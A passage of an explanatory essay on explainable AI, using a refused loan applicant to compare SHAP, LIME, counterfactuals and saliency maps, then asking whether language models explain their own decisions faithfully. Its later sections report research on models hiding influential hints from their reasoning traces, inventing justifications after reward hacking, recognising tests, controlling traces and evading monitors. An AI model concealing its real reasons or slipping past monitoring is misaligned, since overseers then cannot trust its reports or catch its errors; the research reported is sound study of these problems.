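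Real models have the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that in work by Sturmfels and colleagues on a related method, switching from a zero reference to an average one could reverse the sign of most inputs' attributions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point. Sarpong and Commey do not consider this dependence on the reference a failure of the method, since different references suit different questions. They object only when researchers fail to state their reference or present the result as the one true attribution. By that standard, a notice to Ana that lists "debt payments: −40" is incomplete unless it states whom she is being compared with.

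The choice is harder when inputs are related. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP so that the values filled in for missing inputs fit the known ones, but then simplified the calculation by treating inputs as independent. With independent inputs, the software may have the model score a 20-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years, unlike anyone in the training data. But if the values have to fit together, an input that the model never uses can receive an attribution. Suppose Ana's file also contains her age, which the formula ignores. Young people tend to have moved recently, so learning that she is young lowers her expected score, and age receives a negative attribution. A lender that listed age on an American notice for this reason would be naming a factor it had not used. For tables of data, Sarpong and Commey recommend treating inputs as independent by default, and discussing the alternative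 where inputs are closely related.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest approved applicant

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the decision they wanted. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Neither the applicant nor the lender needs to understand how the model works to use this explanation.

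To find a counterfactual, the software searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired result y′, and the second measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one, x. The software increases λ until the output is close enough to y′, so it finds a small change that achieves the result.

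Ana could close her 70-point gap by cutting her debt payments to 7.5 percent, raising her income to 70 thousand euros or staying at her address for another 14 years. Which change is smallest depends on the distance function d. Comparing the raw numbers makes the 14-year wait the smallest, ahead of 17.5 percentage points of debt payments and 35 thousand euros of income. Squaring the differences before adding them favours a combination of smaller changes: an income of about 38 thousand euros, almost 8 more years at her address and debt payments of about 19 percent. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants. If the spreads were 10 thousand euros, 3 years and 6 percentage points, the income rise would measure 3.5, the wait 4.7 and the debt cut 2.9, so the debt cut would be the smallest change.

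Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. With a simple distance function, the counterfactual for one student with a college grade average of 3.7 was that an average of −1.6 would have changed the prediction. After they adjusted the distance function for each variable's spread, the counterfactual changed only the student's entrance exam score. For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race, which showed that the model's predictions depended on it. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

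They also treated inputs as independent, which can be misleading in a case like Ana's. Her debt payments are entered as a percentage of her income, so doubling her income while the percentage stays at 25 means doubling her debt payments too. If she kept paying the same amount in euros, the percentage would fall as her income rose, and she would reach 450 with an income of about 53,000 euros. The advice "Raise your income to 70,000 euros" follows correctly from the formula, but it overstates the income Ana needs by about 17,000 euros.

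### Someone has to choose

The lender could tell Ana that her debt payments took the most points off her score, that she needs to cut them to 7.5 percent, that she needs to double her income, that an income of 50 with debt payments of 15 percent would be enough, or that she should wait 14 years. All of these explanations are faithful to the formula, but some are much more useful to her than others.

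The mathematics does not determine which counterfactual Ana should receive. A lender that sells debt consolidation has a reason to mention debt, and one that doesn't want her to come back could choose the 14-year wait. Wachter and colleagues sensibly recommended giving people several varied counterfactuals and considering which inputs they can change. Following this advice requires knowing something about Ana's circumstances, and the lender still makes the choice unless a regulator or court sets rules for it.

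### Where the methods part company

Debt and residence contribute separately to Ana's score. Suppose another lender refuses applicants only when they have both high debt and a short residence, as Ana does. The reference applicant has low debt and a long residence. If we switch debt to Ana's value first, the applicant is still accepted, and switching residence then causes the refusal. If we switch residence first, debt causes the refusal. Averaged over the two orders, each input accounts for half of the refusal. A counterfactual explanation is more encouraging for Ana, because it shows that changing either input would be enough to avoid refusal.

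If the lender instead refuses applicants when *either* debt is high *or* residence is short, whichever input switches first triggers the refusal. Shapley values therefore split the blame equally again, but this time Ana has to change both inputs to be approved.

| Rule | Debt's share of the blame | Residence's share | What Ana must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if debt is high and residence is short | half | half | either one |
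| Refuse if debt is high or residence is short | half | half | both |

An applicant who saw only the attributions could not tell these rules apart, though one requires twice as many changes as the other. LIME's coefficients would depend on how widely it sampled. If every artificial applicant close to Ana also had high debt and a short residence, all of them would be refused, and LIME would give both inputs a coefficient of zero.

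Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They applied six attribution methods to models for tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and stronger still on text. But on images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both worked with patches of neighbouring pixels.

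Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met disagreements between explanations. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether bankruptcy counted towards or against it. In a separate study, the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

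Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. LIME's raw coefficients measure the effect of a single unit of each input, so they rank years at address first for Ana, at 5 points per year. SHAP also accounts for how far her inputs are from the average, and it ranks debt first because her debt is unusually high. Both rankings are correct. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same reference and treat missing inputs alike before concluding that they conflict. But they also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy every requirement on a short, intuitive list, so better software won't remove every disagreement. As a partial solution, *GRANITE* (2026) proposes looking for regions of the data where the methods agree. It attributes disagreement in other regions to inputs that interact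 or depend on one another.

### Running the same method twice

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computing. With 20 inputs, there are 524,288 groups of other inputs to consider for each input. A fast exact method exists for models made of decision trees, but for other models the software usually estimates the values from samples, so the explanation depends partly on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out the same weakness in LIME.

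Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same models and cases, each time with a new sample of 100 past cases to fill in the missing inputs. In their opening example, one run attributes an applicant's refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length, while the next attributes it to savings, the checking account and credit history. For a neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top input differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs. An improved sampling technique reduced this to 32 percent. On two smaller datasets, including German Credit, the usual top input ranked first about 96 to 97 percent of the time.

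Sampling can change the reasons because it changes the average applicant. If a sample had averages of 44 for income and 5 years at the same address, Ana's attributions would be −18 for income and −15 for residence, and income would move ahead of residence. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the sample with a small set of typical cases. The runs then agreed with each other, but their top three inputs often differed from the top three computed from the full data, so agreement between runs is not evidence of faithfulness.

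They recommend reporting the range of results from several runs. This should be practical, since one of their runs took about 24 hours for 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds each. A lender could run the explanation five times for each refusal and leave out any reason that kept changing.

Other recent results are more reassuring about rankings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical inputs into bands, like the intervals that the Vienna expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose. The sizes of SHAP attributions shifted by up to 59 times the method's own sampling noise, but the top three inputs stayed the same. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept fairly stable ranks while others varied a lot. An American notice can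 list up to about four reasons, and these findings suggest that the first is usually more reliable than the third or fourth.

Researchers have not settled which method is more stable. On the German Credit dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rated LIME the most stable of the methods it tested, while *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME noisier than SHAP, but the two studies measured stability differently. In the first study, LIME also shared only six of its ten most important inputs with the SHAP methods.

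### Different models, different reasons

A faithful explanation describes one model, and another model might have reached the same decision for other reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Models of the same type mostly agreed on the rankings, and the greatest differences were between types, such as decision trees and weighted sums. In one illustration, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but one relies mainly on prior convictions and the other mainly on age.

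Two equally accurate models can use different factors, so their explanations can differ and both be correct. This matters to a defendant, who may be given convictions or age as the explanation depending on which type of model the developer preferred. It also weakens any claim that an attribution identifies the cause of reoffending or default, because an attribution only shows what one model used.

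A dishonest organisation can make its explanations look innocent, so *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns against treating a post hoc audit as a certificate of fairness.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

For images, explanation software often produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model. A map that highlights a bird in a photograph looks convincing, but software could produce a similarly convincing picture by tracing the bird's outline without using the model.

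Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and produced the map again. If the map explains what the model has learned, it should change. In the second, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

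Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed a test in which the model's parameters were randomized. Their maps hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector. Simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed, and so did GradCAM. Some other methods gave maps that still looked right to the eye after randomization, although the direction of the attributions had become random.

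*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method that fails on one kind of image may therefore still be useful on another. Sarpong and Commey note that passing doesn't prove a method is faithful, because a saliency map can respond to the model's parameters and still misrepresent how the model uses them.

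A stronger test uses a model that is known to rely on a particular feature. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text, by Bastings and colleagues, in which researchers insert a telltale word into the training data, confirm that the model has learned to rely on it, and then check whether the explanation method ranks that word near the top. This can show that a method finds one known shortcut, but not that it would find an unknown one. Most organisations can't say that the explanations they send out have passed even this limited test.

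### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid most of these problems by using models that people can understand. She treats a post hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether hers is wrong.

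Even an imitation that always predicts the same result as the original model may use different inputs. Rudin gives the example of an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. It approximated the secret tool with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such approximations "summary statistics" of a model's predictions rather than explanations.

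Saliency maps can be incomplete in a way that makes them useless. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one of the evidence for "husky" and one of the evidence for "flute". The maps look almost the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would think the model had good reasons.

Rudin's argument that explanations "must be wrong" works better against LIME than against counterfactuals. Anyone with access to the lender's model can enter debt payments of 7.5 percent and see whether it approves Ana. If it does, the counterfactual is true, however complex the model is. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change varies from person to person, and because a counterfactual doesn't help a decision-maker combine the score with facts outside the database. A judge using COMPAS, for instance, may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and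 so may not know how far to adjust for it. With a readable model, the judge could see the omission.

Complexity also makes clerical errors more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. If the people entering them made a mistake on each factor 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one mistake.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

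Rudin says that for tabular data with meaningful variables, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. On data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a model that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS using only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

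This comparison is striking, but it is weak evidence about complex machine learning. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her evidence from credit is more relevant. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the FICO data, and her team won a prize with one. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Understanding the model helped the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions considerably.

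Rudin also gives a reason to expect simple models to match black boxes elsewhere. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. She presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular lender will find such a model. But together with the studies Buijsman cites, it makes a good case for requiring lenders that work with tables of data to show that their black boxes are more accurate, instead of assuming it.

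She proposes two rules to that effect. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule looks easier to adopt because a regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as interpretable in every field. It would also give a supervisor a figure to question. Companies that earn money by keeping models secret would resist both rules. Building a good interpretable model can also take more expertise and computing than training a black box.

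Ana's lender already has an interpretable model, but it still has to choose among debt, income and residence when explaining its decision to her. If many accurate models exist, as Rudin suggests, then several interpretable ones may exist, and the lender's reasons for refusing the same person may differ depending on which it uses. Interpretability ensures that the reasons the lender gives are the ones its model used, but the lender still has to defend its choice of that model.

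### Images and text

Critics usually reply that Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would not explain a decision about an image.

Rudin proposes building the explanation into the neural network itself. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, and it calculates the result from those similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can see that two throats match without knowing whether colour, shape or lighting made them match.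 More recently, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built to show how much each patch of an image contributes to the result. The paper reports that the classifier's maps of these contributions changed substantially under the 2018 randomisation test, as they should.

Decisions based on text are harder still to explain, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, because the same prompt can produce different answers and it is unclear whether to explain a word, a phrase or a whole document. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to ordinary training, which rewards prediction but does not tie the output to variables a person could inspect. It proposes training language models for interpretability from the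 start. A lender that scores a table of figures can already test a readable model against its black box, but one that uses a language model to assess applicants' letters has far fewer alternatives to try.

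## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads her application and a short letter about her finances. The model recommends refusing the loan. When the loan officer asks why, it writes that her debt payments are too high for her income. This explanation is easier to read than a list of attributions, and the officer could forward it to Ana the same day. But the recommendation may have depended on something else in the letter, such as her spelling or surname, and the explanation would read the same either way.

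The EU ruling and the American rules both require an explanation to give the real basis of a decision, so a self-explanation doesn't meet either standard just by being sensible.

### Why stated reasons can differ from the real ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running the text so far through all its layers once, which researchers call a forward pass. The calculations in a pass never appear as text, and a single pass can produce the word "refuse". If the officer then asks for reasons, the model generates them like any other text, as a likely continuation of the conversation. The reasons will usually fit the application and the recommendation, but nothing in this process forces them to match the calculations that produced "refuse".

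Training also favours reasons that people find convincing. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out that developers optimise models to give coherent and helpful responses, and that models tend to agree with their users. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people or resembles human reasoning. Plausibility depends on the reader, since a patient may accept technical language in which a doctor would spot a mistake. They cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A plausible but unfaithful explanation makes it harder to see an error that a faithful one could help the reader find.

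Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model for reasons affects how accurately it answers. An officer who asks for a recommendation with reasons may therefore get a different recommendation than an officer who asks only for a yes or no.

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer in a way that a later self-explanation can't, but it may not. One way to test this is to alter the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If damaging the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on it.

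Many researchers treat chain-of-thought traces as explanations anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 research papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 of them also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in some high-stakes fields, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

### The hint test

Nobody has a list of a large model's true reasons to compare with its stated ones. The hint test gets around this by planting a reason:

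1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted option, infer that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a critical essay on this research, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the reasoning traces didn't mention it.

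In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. Some hints were neutral, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer was A. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39 percent of the time. For the troubling hints, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

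The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Traces also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in their traces less than 2 percent of the time. In many traces, they invented arguments for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model gets a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, along with a hint that points to fish. The model argues at length for fish in its trace, giving a reader no reason to suspect a hint.

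### The objection that hints are too easy

Anthropic acknowledged that the questions in its study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, were not hard enough to require a written trace. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the study thinks this greatly limits the result, because noticing a hint takes so little work that a model can do it in one forward pass. The commenter argues that if a task needs many steps that build on each other, the model has to write some of them down, so a reader should be able to find them in the trace.

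METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning. It considers complete faithfulness a very high bar. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it instead asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models, and its experiments suggested that they might.

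This is a good argument for reading traces to catch elaborate misconduct, which would take planning, but it is less relevant to Ana's case. A model can assess a short loan application without writing anything down, so the task is closer to noticing a hint than to working out a long plan. If her surname influenced the recommendation, that too could have happened within a single pass.

### Does the test still work?

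The hint test only works on models that follow hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vanishing signal problem, in which models stop making the mistakes the test depends on as they improve. As evidence, the paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, which stated that Anthropic had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

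Researchers reran the test in 2026 on thirty models, including recent Claude models, and dispute that the signal has vanished. They found that every model still followed some hints, although less often when the hint was wrong. The models also mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones, so an overall disclosure rate depends partly on how many of the hints are wrong.

The rerun also casts some doubt on the original figures. In it, DeepSeek R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported and mentioned them more often. Part of the difference may come from the judge, a separate language model that reads each trace and decides whether it discloses the hint. An older judge found considerably less disclosure than a newer one in the same traces. For many newer models, outsiders can see and test only a summary of the trace. The figures of 25 and 39 percent are good evidence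 that traces often omit an influence, but they are not precise measurements of either model, and they are an even less precise guide to current models.

*Lie to Me* cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Another study it cites found frequent unfaithfulness on ordinary questions with no planted hint.

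### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need the model to misbehave. If an explanation is faithful, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model refuses Ana and gives her debt payments as the reason, an observer can predict that it would treat a similar applicant with much lower debt payments more favourably. The test has four steps:

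1. The model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers choose a similar case.
3. An observer predicts the model's decision in the similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
4. The model decides the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The result is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

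Suppose an observer makes 1,000 predictions about a lender's model and gets 800 right without explanations and 860 right with them. Accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. The formula divides by 0.20 because an observer who is already right 80 percent of the time can improve by at most 20 percentage points. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means accuracy didn't change, and a negative value means it fell. The NSG measures only the net change, so explanations that corrected 90 predictions and spoiled 30 would produce the same score.

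Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came from seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For most datasets, they turned table rows into short descriptions of a person. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Because both came from the dataset, the test avoided the impossible applicants that LIME and SHAP can create. Five language models acted as observers.

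Explanations from all 18 models helped, with an NSG of 11 to 37 percent and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the observers saw reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. Larger models did better up to a point, but NSG was not clearly linked to size among the commercial models.

Some of the remaining errors arise because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which has nothing to do with its explanations. Mayne and colleagues calculated the best possible NSG for an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured scores were 35.6 and 34.9 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

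### The same men die twice

Some explanations mislead observers even when explanations help on average. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened for about 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

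In one example, a car heading towards pedestrians will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders. Anyone relying on that principle would expect the car to continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. GPT-5.2's two answers fit a preference for sparing women, which it didn't mention in its explanation.

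The wider results mostly don't support the conclusion that models conceal social bias, though the example might suggest it. When the task was to predict a person's income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the second case differed in education or occupation, while changes of race, sex or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information. This gives lenders little reassurance, because results for income in 1994 census data may not carry over to a different model reading loan applicants' letters.

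The average NSG also varied by subject. It was 42.8 percent for diabetes but only 6 percent for the moral dilemmas. The explanations were therefore much more informative for medical predictions than for choices about whose life to save, where people might most want reasons.

### Do models have special access to their own reasons?

A sensible explanation might help an observer even if the model had no access to its own reasons. Anyone who knows something about lending can look at Ana's file and suggest that debt was the problem. To test whether self-explanations help only because they are sensible, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from another family's model that had given the same answer.

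Self-explanations did better in every family, but not by much:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(Rounding explains why some differences don't match the other columns exactly.)

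Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning trace, which the outside model didn't have. But the Gemma 3 models don't write reasoning traces, and their own explanations still did slightly better.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue the opposite, that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. The results count against the strong version of this claim, but they also show that the access contributes little. An outside model's guess delivered roughly nine tenths of the gain, so an informed outsider could have supplied most of what makes a self-explanation useful for prediction. An applicant who wants to know what was peculiar to this model's reasoning gets only the small remainder.

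Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models with no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, so it is still unclear whether the findings hold for models that have one.

### Training models to name their reasons

One indirect approach is to train models to rely more on their reasoning traces. Anthropic tried this with hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that models would disclose more in their traces if they used them more. The rate at which models disclosed hints initially rose by a relative 63 percent on one test and 41 percent on another, but then levelled off at 28 and 20 percent, respectively.

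In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded faithfulness directly. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and compared the model's answers before and after. In their example, the model must decide whether Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report to be helpful or to take credit. It first chooses helpfulness. If adding "secretly" before "stays late" changes the answer to taking credit, the added word must have caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention that word.

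The model earned a reward only when its explanation matched the insertion's effect:

| | Insertion changed the answer | Insertion didn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions it | reward | no reward |
| Explanation leaves it out | no reward | reward |

To measure progress across a whole dataset, Cheah and colleagues used the correlation between whether an insertion was influential and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model can't do well on this measure by mentioning every insertion or by mentioning none. For example, if 50 of 100 questions contain an influential insertion and the other 50 a harmless one, and the explanations mention 40 of the influential insertions and 10 of the harmless ones, the correlation is 0.6.

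Before training, the correlation between mention and influence was near zero in both models the researchers used, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Training raised it to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of questions used in training and 0.691 on a dataset the models hadn't trained on. The researchers checked that the models weren't gaming the reward by shortening their explanations or copying out the question.

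In a simpler form of training, Cheah and colleagues taught models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose above 0.66. Yet when the same models explained their decisions, they still tended to leave out the words that had influenced them.

The method transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. Training Llama on randomly inserted words made it slightly better at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion, but training it on stated opinions didn't help it disclose the effect of inserted words. Qwen's training didn't transfer in either direction. A lender would probably have to train a model on the influences it worries about, such as surnames and postcodes, and then test it on others. It would have to start again with each new model, because a word that sways one model may have no effect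 on another. Both models in the study are small by current standards.

Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training reward. They also found signs, in successive versions of one open model, that ordinary training after the initial stage may already increase faithfulness. A model trained on NSG might learn to score well on it without becoming more faithful in other respects, so developers would need a different measure to check the result.

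### Explanations people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by actionability as well as faithfulness. An explanation is actionable if it helps people make better decisions and take effective action. They describe self-explanations as potentially "highly actionable" even though their faithfulness is questionable. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability doesn't replace faithfulness but complements it. If Ana spends two years paying off debt because of an explanation that had nothing to do with why she was refused, the advice was useless even though it was easy to act on.

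They suggest using language models in ways that don't depend on self-knowledge. A model could put the output of a more reliable explanation method into plain language, but someone would have to check the wording because the model might leave things out or invent causes. It could also present arguments for a person to weigh. For example, it might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor decide. The doctor can assess that evidence without knowing how the model selected it, though a one-sided selection could still mislead. Their proposals for measuring actionability are preliminary, so nobody knows yet how well current models would do.

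Actionable claims have the practical advantage that the officer can test them, as with any counterfactual, by changing Ana's application and running the model again. With a language model, the officer should do this several times, because the answer may vary from run to run and because Herrewijnen and colleagues report that even a missing comma can change a model's output. If the changed application passes consistently, Ana can rely on the advice for as long as the lender keeps the same model and instructions. The officer can also test the surname and the spelling this way, even if the explanation didn't mention them.

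### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it says. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, trace how those patterns affect one another and the output, and then alter a pattern to see whether the output changes. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one.

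Tracing can therefore reveal that an explanation is false even when it reads well. However, the researchers reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured just part of the calculation.

Developers also analyse a model's internal states to look for influences it may not have put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one such procedure, used on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews transcripts of safety tests, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect a state to something the model did. The evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice scored at least 6 in 43 percent of the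 transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the published results don't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour.

A similar procedure could in principle look for signs that an applicant's surname had affected a recommendation. It would find only the influences someone thought to look for, and a lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal states.

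### What developers report about their newest models

Recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic focus more on monitorability than on explanations for users. Monitorability is how well someone reading a trace can detect misbehaviour. It overlaps with faithfulness, but *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its traces leave out key factors.

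In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The trade publication Forkast links the decline to recurrent depth, a technique it says produces less legible traces. It also reports that a measure of the model's control over its trace rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in Astra. A trace is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer if the model can control what the trace contains.

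In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that it has seen no sign of hidden reasoning disguised as ordinary text. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded its caveats to state that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

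Anthropic reports similar findings but draws a more cautious conclusion. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its trace and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

Most of these tests concern models that evade oversight, and there is no obvious reason for a model to do that when recommending a loan decision. But the tests undermine the assumption that traces will become more informative as models improve. A lender that switched to a newer model for its accuracy could get traces that reveal less about why it refused Ana.

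## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

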